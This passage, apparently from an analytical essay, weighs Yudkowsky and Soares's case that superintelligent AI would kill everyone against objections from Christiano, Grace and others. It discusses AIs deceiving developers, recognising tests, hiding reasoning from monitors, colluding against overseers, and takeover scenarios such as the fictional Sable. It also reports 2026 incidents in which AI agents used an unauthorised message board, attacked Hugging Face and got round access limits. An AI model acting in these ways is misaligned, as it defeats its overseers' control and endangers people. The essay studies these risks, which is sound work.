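Yudkowsky's argument depends only on a weaker version of the second claim. People can learn from weaker AIs, but the most important lessons may not carry over, because an AI that could defeat humanity has a choice that earlier AIs never had. In the parachute example, the flaws would appear only at full altitude. If that is true of all ten parts, the chance of survival stays at 11 per cent however often the makers use the tower.

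Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement. "Before" is the period when an AI could not kill everyone, and "After" begins when it could. Suppose, they write, that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and first make him mock dictator of your town. The townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. The test would still be useful if Bob abused the mock office, because everyone would then know not to give him the real one. Similarly, tests on weaker AIs can expose a bad system more easily than they can confirm that a system is good.

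The remedy for CoinRun has the same limit. Developers can move a coin, but they can't safely put a real opportunity to take over the world into the training data. They could make a weaker AI believe it had such an opportunity and train it not to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would use fake weapons to train an AI dim enough to be fooled. They think being told you have a weapon is noticeably different from building one yourself and understanding it in detail. Researchers with a good enough theory of how AIs think could predict how the two states of mind relate, but that theory would also face its first real test After.

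Their historical example is Newton's mechanics. They imagine aliens who promise humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have a huge record of successful predictions, but they would still fail because the laws become inaccurate near the speed of light. One of the few warnings would be a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

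But the error in Newton's laws grows gradually with speed. A clock on a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would run 0.5 per cent slow, and at half the speed of light, 13 per cent slow. Engineers who sent out faster and faster test probes would find the error before they risked the delivery. The example therefore supports stopping only if AI has no equivalent of those intermediate speeds.

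Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study and the first AI so strong that mistakes can't be undone. He suspects they assume a jump in ability. He thinks that without one, developers could keep using each generation of AIs to make the next one safer.

Their argument doesn't depend on a jump in ability, because an AI's best choice can change abruptly while its abilities rise smoothly. A misaligned AI has reason to behave well if it would probably lose a conflict, but not if it is slightly stronger and would probably win. One reader of Christiano's post argued that developers would therefore never get examples of betrayal to train on, since the AI would wait until it was confident. But that requires every such AI to judge its chances well and be willing to wait. An AI that overrated itself would act too early, and so might one whose developers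 were about to replace it. Another reader expected AIs to try deceiving people before they could do it competently, which would give developers some chances to learn.

Lessons could also fail to carry over if the dangerous AI has a different design. One researcher who replied to Christiano expected it to be more like the human brain than like a language model, and thought that safety work on language models would not cover it. He thought such AIs could plausibly become able to destroy the world within a couple of years of becoming the field's main focus, or even before most people had noticed them.

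### Giving the research to AIs

Christiano expects AIs to help with alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous. They would start small, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks early systems will carry out large projects by combining abilities learned on small tasks, where training can give quick feedback. He also thinks an AI trained mainly for research, and given tools for it, will probably become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulating people.

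Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this idea in chapter 11. OpenAI's superalignment programme aimed to have AIs do much of the alignment research. The programme collapsed, but one of its leaders moved to Anthropic, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the idea is now central to Anthropic's strategy. They argue that an AI able to discover by itself how to align a superintelligence would be too intelligent and too dangerous to trust. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that a solution would probably require a far better understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. They say an AI able to supply that understanding could also plan and deceive.

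This is a good reason not to hand the whole problem to one brilliant AI, but a weaker objection to giving many limited AIs small pieces of the work, which is closer to what Christiano describes. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out that some AIs could be both capable enough to produce useful insights and aligned enough not to murder anyone. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development also supports Christiano's view, since Claude does this work under human supervision and has not overpowered anyone. However, the figure covers AI research in general, and much of that research makes AI more powerful.

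Faster alignment research does not help if research on more powerful AI speeds up equally. Suppose that at the present pace alignment would take 30 years, as Yudkowsky suggested in TIME, and building an AI able to overpower humanity would take ten. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes six years and the dangerous AI still arrives first, after two. To finish in time, alignment research would have to speed up at least three times as much as research on more powerful AI.

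Weaker AIs may instead speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. One critic of Christiano pointed out that progress in AI research may be much easier to score automatically than progress in alignment, and AIs learn fastest where scoring is easy. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, most research that helps people point AIs at a goal probably also helps them build more capable ones. Christiano concedes that AI assistance does not make the problem go away.

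### The AI that thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9

Christiano also called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the field. He agreed that the problem is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, but objected to Yudkowsky's confidence. He thinks Yudkowsky tends to show that one version of a technique would fail, when what matters is whether future researchers can find any version that works.

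Yudkowsky is not hostile to this research. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also part of the supplement, he describes a demonstration he applauded. The presenters asked a language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. They then identified the parts of the network that had been most active, especially at the word "bigger", and read English summaries of what had activated those parts before. Some of the most active parts were associated with the attacks of 11 September 2001, dates, or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the presenters suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

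In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs could help with interpretability, but reply that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it. The demonstration is partly a counterexample, because the presenters saw a fault and fixed it. But they already knew which number was bigger, so they could tell that the model was wrong and the repair had worked. Someone looking for an unwanted goal might not know what to look for, or whether suppressing one sign of the goal had removed it.

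Progress in interpretability since 2022 has disappointed many who hoped to fully understand AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts how researchers learned to match patterns of activity in a network to concepts, and how tens of millions of dollars then went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple AIs were failing on real language models, and teams that mapped the same AI were getting different results. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely but now considers interpretability one useful tool among many. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and members of his team urged other researchers to choose concrete problems and measure their progress on test tasks.

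Yudkowsky was pessimistic about how much of a network people would understand, and by 2025 his pessimism had held up fairly well. Christiano's objection was also about what people could do with a limited understanding, and the record on that is less discouraging. A tool that finds some hidden faults is valuable even if it misses others, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

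Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, which has also given developers an easier way to inspect an AI's thinking. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to check a future AI's memories, outputs and messages for signs of malice. But in September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. That doesn't mean monitoring is impossible, and this is one company's account of one model. Still, it is an example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since the model has become more capable while a method of checking it has become less reliable.

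### Studying deception in advance

In point 13 of the List of Lethalities, Yudkowsky argues that many problems will stay hidden until AI is dangerous. One reason is that an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned. Christiano replies that researchers can study this problem in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argues, everyone dies whether or not other problems remain hidden. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and study those too. He concludes that hidden problems have little effect on the chance of success.

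That argument doesn't account for time. If researchers had ten years and needed eight of them to make AIs stop hiding their faults, they would have two left to fix the faults they then discovered.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that AIs that people can fool differ from AIs that can win. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, they add that today's AIs can already tell in many circumstances when someone is testing them. This makes test results harder to trust, but it also supports Christiano, because the ability to recognise a test is part of what an AI needs to deceive its developers, and it has appeared in systems that people can study safely.

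Christiano also doubts that AIs will hide their abilities while they wait for an opportunity. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training should weed out any that hold back. Readers objected that training does not correct every fault, and that an AI might perform well in fields with plenty of data while failing on purpose where data is scarce. Alignment research could be such a field, because it has few solved problems to show what a good answer looks like.

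If developers catch an AI reasoning about how to deceive them, they still have to decide what to do. Yudkowsky had warned that training against such thoughts might only teach the AI to hide them, and one participant in a later discussion concluded from this that developers would have to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would. They describe a young AI that openly says it will betray its operators once it matures. The company blames alarmist writing in the training data and trains the AI to stop saying so. The researchers in this story get the warning Christiano hopes for but fail to use it, which is the institutional failure he also worries about.

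### Checking an AI's answer

An AI's research is useful only if people can tell whether it is right. Yudkowsky argued in the List of Lethalities that people couldn't check a plan strong enough to save the world. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because he finds it much easier to verify a result than to produce one in virtually every field of research. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares say flatly that humans cannot tell right solutions to alignment from wrong ones, which Kraus calls a rather bold claim.

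Checking an AI's proposals can be much easier than producing them and still not be reliable enough. Suppose an AI submits 100 proposals, of which one would work. If a reviewer recognises the good one and rejects 90 per cent of the others, about ten bad proposals also pass, so a proposal that passes has only a 9 per cent chance of being right. If the reviewer rejects 99.9 per cent of the bad ones, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that developers who keep asking for new ideas until they can find no flaw may end up with an idea too complicated for them to see its flaws. A deceptive AI would make this worse by submitting proposals with flaws that the reviewer tends to miss.

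In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science, but that some forms may be especially hard to evaluate. He distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. AIs can help people judge the work, but how much they can help is an open question. He thinks it would be hard, for example, to help average online pieceworkers evaluate new research in string theory. The alternative is to examine the AI that did the research and decide whether to trust it. That requires knowing whether its good behaviour in tests will continue, which is the problem the research was supposed to solve.

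Yudkowsky and Soares cite the plans that AI researchers already propose to one another, with years to think and nobody trying to fool them, as evidence that people check badly. They also use the example of passwords. At a thousand guesses a second, a computer needs about three days to guess a typical short password full of symbols, but 550 years to guess four ordinary words chosen at random. The person who wrote the official American guidelines calling for symbols apologised in 2017, yet many banks still required them in 2025. This example shows that institutions can ignore a good answer even when it is easy to check, since anyone who can count the possible passwords can check this one. It therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's distrust of companies more than their claim that people check badly.

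### Which plans Yudkowsky and Soares discuss

Christiano complained in 2022 that the List of Lethalities did not engage with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss particular plans, including AI-assisted research, Musk's proposal to make AI seek the truth, and a proposal by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, to make it submissive. They reply to Musk and LeCun that nobody knows how to make an AI care about truth or obedience, and that one that cared only about truth would have no use for happy, free humans. These are fair criticisms of influential people's plans, but few alignment researchers would call either plan the best available.

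A more serious hope is to train AIs to find faults in one another's proposals. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs set to watch one another would strike deals and leave humans out. Christiano thinks this misunderstands the plan, in which developers would use training to select an AI that raises compelling objections, just as they might select one that plays a game well. The plan doesn't rely on the AIs wanting to keep one another honest. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a scheme in which several superintelligences police one another still gets only one attempt. That is true of every scheme, and it doesn't address how the fault-finding AIs Christiano describes would be trained.

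Christiano adds that only one of many possible approaches has to work. If four independent approaches each had a 20 per cent chance of working, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one did. But the approaches may not be independent. If all four depended on lessons from weaker AIs, and those lessons did not carry over to stronger ones, all four would fail, and trying four would be little better than trying one.

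### A failure that people survived

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks.

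Christiano's argument leads one to expect failures like this. The agents misbehaved seriously before they could overpower anyone. People noticed, outside investigators studied what had happened, and the company changed its plans. The agents also gave researchers a real example of AIs cooperating against their developers' wishes, which in 2022 had been mostly theoretical.

The incident is less reassuring if people needed to learn the lesson quickly. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were probably behind it. In September another OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause. The company had not learned enough from the first failure to prevent the second. Neither incident shows how an AI would behave if it had a real chance of winning, so in Yudkowsky and Soares's terms both belong to the period Before.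 The break-in is strong evidence that people can learn from failures before the critical try, but it doesn't show whether they will have learned enough by then.

### Verdicts on learning from weaker AIs

Christiano's complaint about ignored proposals is the hardest of the objections to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the plan to have AIs do alignment research, but the complaint also covers training AIs to criticise one another, and there is no known reply to his version of that proposal.

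| Christiano's objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One critical try does not mean that people can learn nothing before it (1) | Answered in the text | Chapter 10: the conditions that matter may differ from any that engineers can test |
| AIs will help with alignment research before they are lethal (7) | Answered in the text | Chapter 11: an AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust |
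| Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about interpretability (14) | Answered in the text | Seeing a fault does not mean being able to fix it |
| Researchers can study deception in advance (16) | Answered outside it | AIs that people can fool differ from AIs with a real chance to win |
| Yudkowsky ignores the most serious proposals (17) | Unanswered | No reply found on training AIs to criticise one another's proposals |
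| Checking work is easier than producing it (19) | Answered outside it | Developers may accept an idea only because it is too complicated for them to see its flaws |

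## Whether a superintelligence could and would kill everyone

A failure on the first critical try is final only if the AI can defeat humanity and has some reason to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show both, because ability doesn't imply motive. The government of a large nuclear power, for example, could kill a great many people but has no wish to. They also have to show that the motive extends to killing everyone, because an AI that seized control and left some people alive would not fit the book's title.

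### Losing to Stockfish

Someone who plays chess against Stockfish can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could do that would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky used this comparison in TIME, and he and Soares reason the same way in the book, where they don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. Their best guess, quoted in a 2025 review of the book in the AI newsletter Transformer, is that it would use technology people didn't know was possible. They compare this to the Aztecs facing guns.

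Contests of skill can become extremely lopsided. Under the Elo system that rates chess players, someone rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 per cent, and someone 2,000 points below should score about one point in 100,000 games. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points.

But both sides in chess start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had to play without its queen and rooks, a competent club player would beat it. An AI that has just escaped from a laboratory has no legal standing and no army, and Grace knows of no reason to think that a lead in intelligence eventually makes up for every other disadvantage. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One reply is that humans are all about equally clever, so comparing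 them shows little. Grace thinks the human range is wide, at least in some fields. In chess, computers took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur level to the level of the world champion.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), an otherwise exasperated review, calls the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone the strongest part of the book. The reviewer, a parent, prefers the example of a five-year-old who is astounded that an adult can work out what happened from the superglue on the floor, the superglue on the child's hands and the tube missing from the garage. Children can't guess which details will give them away, and the reviewer expects that plans to imprison a superintelligence would fail for the same reason. But parents also own the house and control the money, so the example doesn't separate intelligence from the other advantages on Grace's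 list.

The reviewer's second argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that people probably wouldn't keep to the rules even if experts designed a perfect prison for an AI. People already copy long stretches of AI output and run it on their own computers unsupervised.

### How Sable takes over

Chapters 7 to 9 describe one way for an AI to overcome a bad starting position. After Sable escapes from Galvanic, it explores many ways of gaining power. It eventually releases a contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to AI for cures. The story also includes tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond, which Collier recognises as an old favourite of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they aren't predicting this sequence of events. They use it to illustrate that the smartest party in a conflict has many options nobody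 else has thought of.

The story is closer to Grace's view of power than to a chess game. Sable cannot outplay humanity from inside a computer, so it makes people depend on it. This is more believable than instant victory through superior thinking, but it is slower and gives people more chances to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the steps and decided that each would succeed, so the story shows how a takeover might happen but not how likely it is.

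### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Grace disputes an argument often made in books about AI, that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent would dominate humans. She thinks a person's power comes mostly from the intelligence of other people, who shared what they learned and saved it up over thousands of years. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a man of average intelligence in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Grace writes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

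So an AI twice as clever as any human would have the same technology as everyone else, not technology twice as good, though it could perhaps buy more of it. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years. The famously intelligent mathematician John von Neumann joined the project, but he could not quickly finish the remaining work by himself. Anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is therefore confusing what one person can do with what a society can do.

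She allows for exceptions. Suppose mathematical problems come in levels, and the best mathematicians can solve level nine, but humanity as a whole can't solve level ten. The first AI to solve level ten would then surpass all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematicians.

Grace's own best guess also weakens the objection. She thinks AIs will probably be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If power comes from those things, AIs could be even more powerful than the usual argument suggests. Developers can also run many copies of the same model. A hundred thousand copies, each as able as a Manhattan Project scientist and ten times as fast, could do three years of that project's thinking in under four months. But most people on the project were building and running plants, and faster thinking would not have sped up physical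 processes such as the setting of concrete.

The total amount of thinking AIs do therefore matters, and Grace complains that the usual argument leaves it out. All the world's AIs probably can't take over if together they are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can if they are as capable as a million modern civilisations. Only the thinking that AIs direct at their own goals counts, and most of their thinking might go to tasks people set them.

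She adds that much of a person's power depends on what society lets them do. An employee, a citizen and a president have very different amounts of power, regardless of their intelligence. If AIs have no rights and their owners keep what the AIs earn, AIs will find it hard to build up power gradually. It is unclear how long this will last. The Argument's reviewer notes that some AI agents have already persuaded people to give them large amounts of money, and that companies want AI employees who can act as independently as human ones.

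The book's thesis is about an AI that outperforms humanity as a whole, while Grace's argument is about the stage before that, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Grace's argument makes a sudden takeover by a single AI not much smarter than a person look unlikely, which gives some reason to expect a period in which people live with AIs that are impressive but beatable.

### People with tools, and tasks with little room for improvement

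People will also have AI tools. Grace points out that an AI agent making art in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using 2022 art programs. If each new ability becomes available as a tool, agents may never get far ahead of people at the tasks that matter most.

Grace lists three advantages that an agent might keep over a tool. If training always produces agents, there may be no tool with the same abilities. An agent also knows the final goal and can fit each step to it. And it can use its abilities more smoothly, as someone who multiplies quickly in their head can do so more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Grace thinks this last advantage helps with buying groceries but hardly at all with large financial decisions, when anyone has time to get out a calculator. People may also prefer a slightly worse tool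 to an agent they can't trust.

A reader replied that if an AI is better than a human, two AIs working together will be better than a human and an AI, making the human a "third wheel". Roughly this happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player with a program could improve on the program's play, but the human contribution shrank as programs got better. So even if tools keep people competitive for a time, they may not do so permanently. Tools also help less in fast-moving conflicts, and Grace lists responding to rapidly changing strategic situations as something agents would do better.

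Some tasks have little room for improvement. No machine can beat the best humans at noughts and crosses if both play perfectly, and a superintelligence might not forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, because small errors in the starting data grow quickly. Grace suggests that forks may already be 95 per cent as good as they can be. She therefore thinks AI might be only a little better than people at many important things, though she guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall.

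Her examples support Yudkowsky more than they first appear to, because a takeover would be a competition, and she counts competitive tasks among those with plenty of room for improvement. Each side gains by being better than the other, however good both already are. The difficulty of forecasting the weather might upset an elaborate plan, but an AI that could respond faster than its opponents wouldn't need to predict everything.

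### What the argument implies about corporations

Grace's last objection is to the whole argument, which she restates with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, and doing so helps them make money. Their goals differ from humanity's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things far beyond what any individual can do. By the same reasoning, corporations would take control of the future and leave it about as valuable as an empty universe. They do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to cause extinction.

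She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, and that corporations may not be smart or consistent enough to be so dangerous. She responds that if those facts are what keep corporations safe, anyone who argues that AI is deadly has to state them and show that they don't apply to AI.

That is a fair demand, and a defender of the book can meet much of it. A corporation cannot kill everyone without killing its own staff, and its plans depend on people who might refuse to carry them out or tell the police. It also cannot make decisions faster than its employees can discuss them. An AI that could do without human workers would have none of these restraints. The comparison is most useful for the years before that, when an AI with bad goals would still need people to build its machines and run its power stations. Laws, rivals and disloyal staff might then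 restrain it as they do a corporation.

### What the other AIs would be doing

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that an extraordinarily powerful AI could overpower today's world if it suddenly appeared, but he doesn't expect that to happen. He argues that by the time an AI can build the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's stories, slightly weaker AIs will already have either transformed human research or killed people "in more boring ways". He also expects training to weed out AIs that hide their abilities, so he thinks earlier AIs will have openly done something slightly less impressive.

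Part of this is no comfort, since the boring ways are still fatal. But the rest means that an AI attempting a takeover would face people with much better technology and defences than they have now. One reader pointed out that a storyteller therefore has to choose between a weaker AI, which may not manage to kill everyone, and a stronger one that arrives in a world already full of powerful and perhaps aligned AIs. Sable is the weaker kind, and it starts to win without decisive technology and before it can make itself much smarter. With this story, Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI need not be all-powerful to be dangerous, but they don't establish that other AIs would have changed the world so little by then.

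Those other AIs might also protect people by checking one another, but Yudkowsky expects them to make a deal instead. They might be able to trust each other's promises by reading each other's code. Christiano doubts that this will matter early on, because he thinks the first powerful AIs will probably be so messy that they can understand one another only by watching how they behave, much as people do. He adds that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires both that AIs would want to cooperate against people and that training would fail to make them useful as critics despite that desire. If either claim is false, the checks might work, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky switches between the two without establishing both.

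The first claim looks stronger than it did in 2022. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated through an ordinary message board, without needing to verify each other's code. But they weren't trying to catch each other out, so the incident doesn't show how AIs trained as critics would behave.

Rivalry between AIs wouldn't necessarily help people. A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else. The commenter expected much the same from competing AIs, which might seem united to the people they were displacing even if they saw each other as rivals.

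### Debate champions and canvassers

Checks of this kind also fail if the AIs can talk their human judges into anything. Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to carry out a pivotal act could also manipulate people so well that having AIs debate each other would be pointless. Christiano expects an AI trained and equipped for research to surpass people at research before it surpasses them at manipulation. He adds that many AIs would work together on research, while one trying to win over a judge would often be working alone. He also expects people to be easier to beat at scientific research because it is a recent activity, whereas humans have always tried to influence one another and so are relatively well prepared for manipulation. He held this last view only "very weakly", and said that the order could go either way.

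There is some evidence that by August 2026 AI had overtaken experts at persuasion but still depended on people for much of AI research. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. In August, Anthropic judged that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising.

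This counts against Christiano's guess, though the two kinds of work are hard to compare. AIs are generally better at short tasks, and a canvasser's conversation may last minutes while a research project may last months, so task length may explain part of the difference. Persuading a stranger to donate is also easier than what Christiano has in mind, which is persuading a wary judge who hears an equally skilled AI argue the other side. The finding is more directly worrying for the period before any superintelligence, because an AI that lacks money and allies could use persuasion to get them.

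### Forty-one stones

Even if a superintelligence could kill everyone, it would need a reason to. Chapter 5 opens with a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests. Humans don't arrange their houses to contain a prime number of stones, because nothing they want depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be just as unlikely to fill the future with flourishing people, because there would almost certainly be a more efficient way to get whatever strange things it wanted.

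People would then die because the AI had other uses for what keeps them alive. In his 2023 post, Soares says that if an AI surrounded the sun with machines to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI paid no attention to the people on it. He argues that the AI would have reason to take the Earth's energy if it yielded more than collecting it used, even though there is more energy elsewhere, because the AI could take both. His second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first.

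Grace doubts that many goals would make a takeover worthwhile. She would like some romance in her life, and controlling the universe would help, but trying to seize it would be a ridiculous way to find a partner. Her objection depends on how hard a takeover would be for an AI. Suppose an AI could get 40 per cent of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything by taking over, and nothing if the attempt failed. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. An AI with modest abilities would often do better to cooperate, but Grace's objection has much less force for an AI that would be almost certain to succeed.

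### Horses, monkeys and five old hopes

According to Collier, Yudkowsky and Soares reply in chapter 5 to five reasons for hope: people might be useful to an AI, they might be trading partners, some altered variety of human might be useful, people might make good pets, and the AI might not care enough to kill them. Their main answer to the first four is that a superintelligence could use the same matter and energy to make something that suited it better.

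The economic principle of comparative advantage gives some support to the hope for trade. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 circuit boards or 1,000 shirts in an hour, and a person can make one circuit board or four shirts. The AI is better at both, but both can still gain by trading two shirts for each board. The person can spend the hour making four shirts and swap them for two boards, instead of making only one board. The AI gets four shirts for two boards, when it would have had to give up four boards to make the shirts itself.

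Suppose that the land, food and energy that support the person for that hour would let the AI make ten more boards. The AI gains two boards by trading and ten by taking the resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), remarks that the law of comparative advantage never guaranteed that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived. The law compares trading with not trading, and doesn't cover the case in which one party can take what the other has.

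In the online supplement's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example of horses. They write that the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak in about 1910, and that most of the remaining horses are there because some people like them. They argue that there would be even fewer if someone invented artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. An AI that enjoyed something about humans could likewise make a pet that had more of it. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might also alter them to suit its taste, in the way that many conservationists would happily rid nature of the mosquitoes that kill children.

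Transformer's reviewer thinks the book still doesn't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. A reader referred the reviewer to the page on horses and added that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. That is good evidence that a powerful species can destroy weaker ones without meaning to. But people also spend money and give up some land to protect monkeys that are of no practical use to them, which gives the reviewer some support. The difference between wiping out most monkeys and wiping out all of them matters here because the title's claim is that everyone dies.

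Collier finds some of the five replies good and others less convincing. Her main complaint is that the same exchange had already taken place in 2008. An old answer can still be right, but by choosing these opponents the book omits the best recent objection to the claim that everyone would die. Christiano had made that objection directly to Soares in 2023.

### A trillionth of the universe

Christiano replied to Soares's post that an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance is "more like a 50% than a 99%". He wanted Soares to estimate how much an AI would gain by killing people rather than sparing them. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month. A civilisation only moderately more advanced than ours could guard itself against human interference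 using less than a trillionth of its resources.

A slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh such a small gain. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and Christiano points out that people would willingly spend far more than that on many things, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and he knows of no good reason to be confident that it would care nothing for the civilisation that built it. The AI might also want to stay on good terms with other powerful beings who would disapprove of the killing.

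Christiano thinks several other causes of mass death are more likely than an AI's indifference to people. Rival AIs at war might destroy the human habitat in a race for resources, because a lead of a few days could decide the war even if it didn't change how much either side could eventually collect. Relatively weak AIs might kill people while taking over, perhaps to carry out threats. An AI might also dislike people, or want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre.

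Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about the question and had meant only to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill people. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected such an AI to make an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as death. He also said he was not arguing with high confidence against every future in which humanity survives on a small scale, such as one in which aliens buy stored human minds from the AI.

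They continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano argued there that humans care a little about what weaker creatures actually want, and would not go on "helping" a creature that clearly hated the help. Soares thought this was much harder than it sounds. He argued that some teenagers would ruin their lives if given the power to make their current philosophy permanent, so even a well-meaning helper can do great damage by granting wishes. One participant replied that a helper who worried about this could just leave the creatures alone. Another, who hated factory farming and would have paid a lot to end it, admitted feeling no regret at the idea of a future without chickens.

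Yudkowsky has another reason to expect no kindness at all from AIs. In one participant's summary, human kindness depends on many accidents of history, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others through empathy. Aliens might have gone through something similar, but AIs will not have. The participant found this unconvincing because it shows only that AIs cannot become kind in the way humans did. The argument also omits that AIs learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who had those habits.

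The supplement takes up Christiano's version of the objection, which the book does not. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They reply that this phrase could mean many things, most of them bad. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or satisfy their spite as readily as their love. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and make a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They add that the AI's other preferences might distort any small preference it had for human welfare.

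These examples show that a little concern for people isn't enough to give them a good future, but they don't show that everyone would die, since in several of them people go on living, though unhappily or under someone else's control. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against hoping for a wonderful future than against Christiano, who was disputing the claim that nearly everyone would be killed.

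### Losing control and dying out

An AI takeover, in which people permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them, could happen without extinction. Many peoples conquered by empires lost that power but survived, and the same might happen if AIs gathered power in the gradual way that Grace describes.

People who agree that a takeover is likely can differ greatly on extinction. One participant in the discussion under Soares's 2023 post estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and that in two thirds of those cases it would kill everyone. That gives about a one in three chance of extinction after a takeover. The participant later lowered the first figure to about 20 per cent, which would make the chance of extinction about 13 per cent if the second figure stayed the same. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*,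 from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts large numbers of deaths but calls literal extinction unlikely. All of these are guesses about minds that don't exist yet, and the participant's change from 50 to 20 per cent shows how loosely the evidence constrains them.

An AI that outperforms all of humanity could presumably either rule people or kill them, so the arguments about ability support both takeover and extinction. The arguments about motive support takeover more strongly. An AI with almost any large ambition has a reason to make sure people can't stop it. It has a reason to kill everyone only if it also cares too little about people to use even a trillionth of its resources to keep them alive, or wants something that conflicts with their survival. Yudkowsky and Soares make total indifference seem possible, and perhaps likely for an AI with very alien goals, but they have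 not shown that it is nearly certain.

This may matter little to someone deciding how seriously to take AI. Christiano says he would find the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable at 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and Redwood Research doubts that moderate disagreement about the number should change what people do. It matters more for what campaigners tell the public. One critic of Soares compared the claim that everyone will almost certainly die to a climate activist's claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Most people care more about whether they and their families survive than about who controls distant galaxies, so they will take "dies" literally.

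### Verdicts on ability and motive

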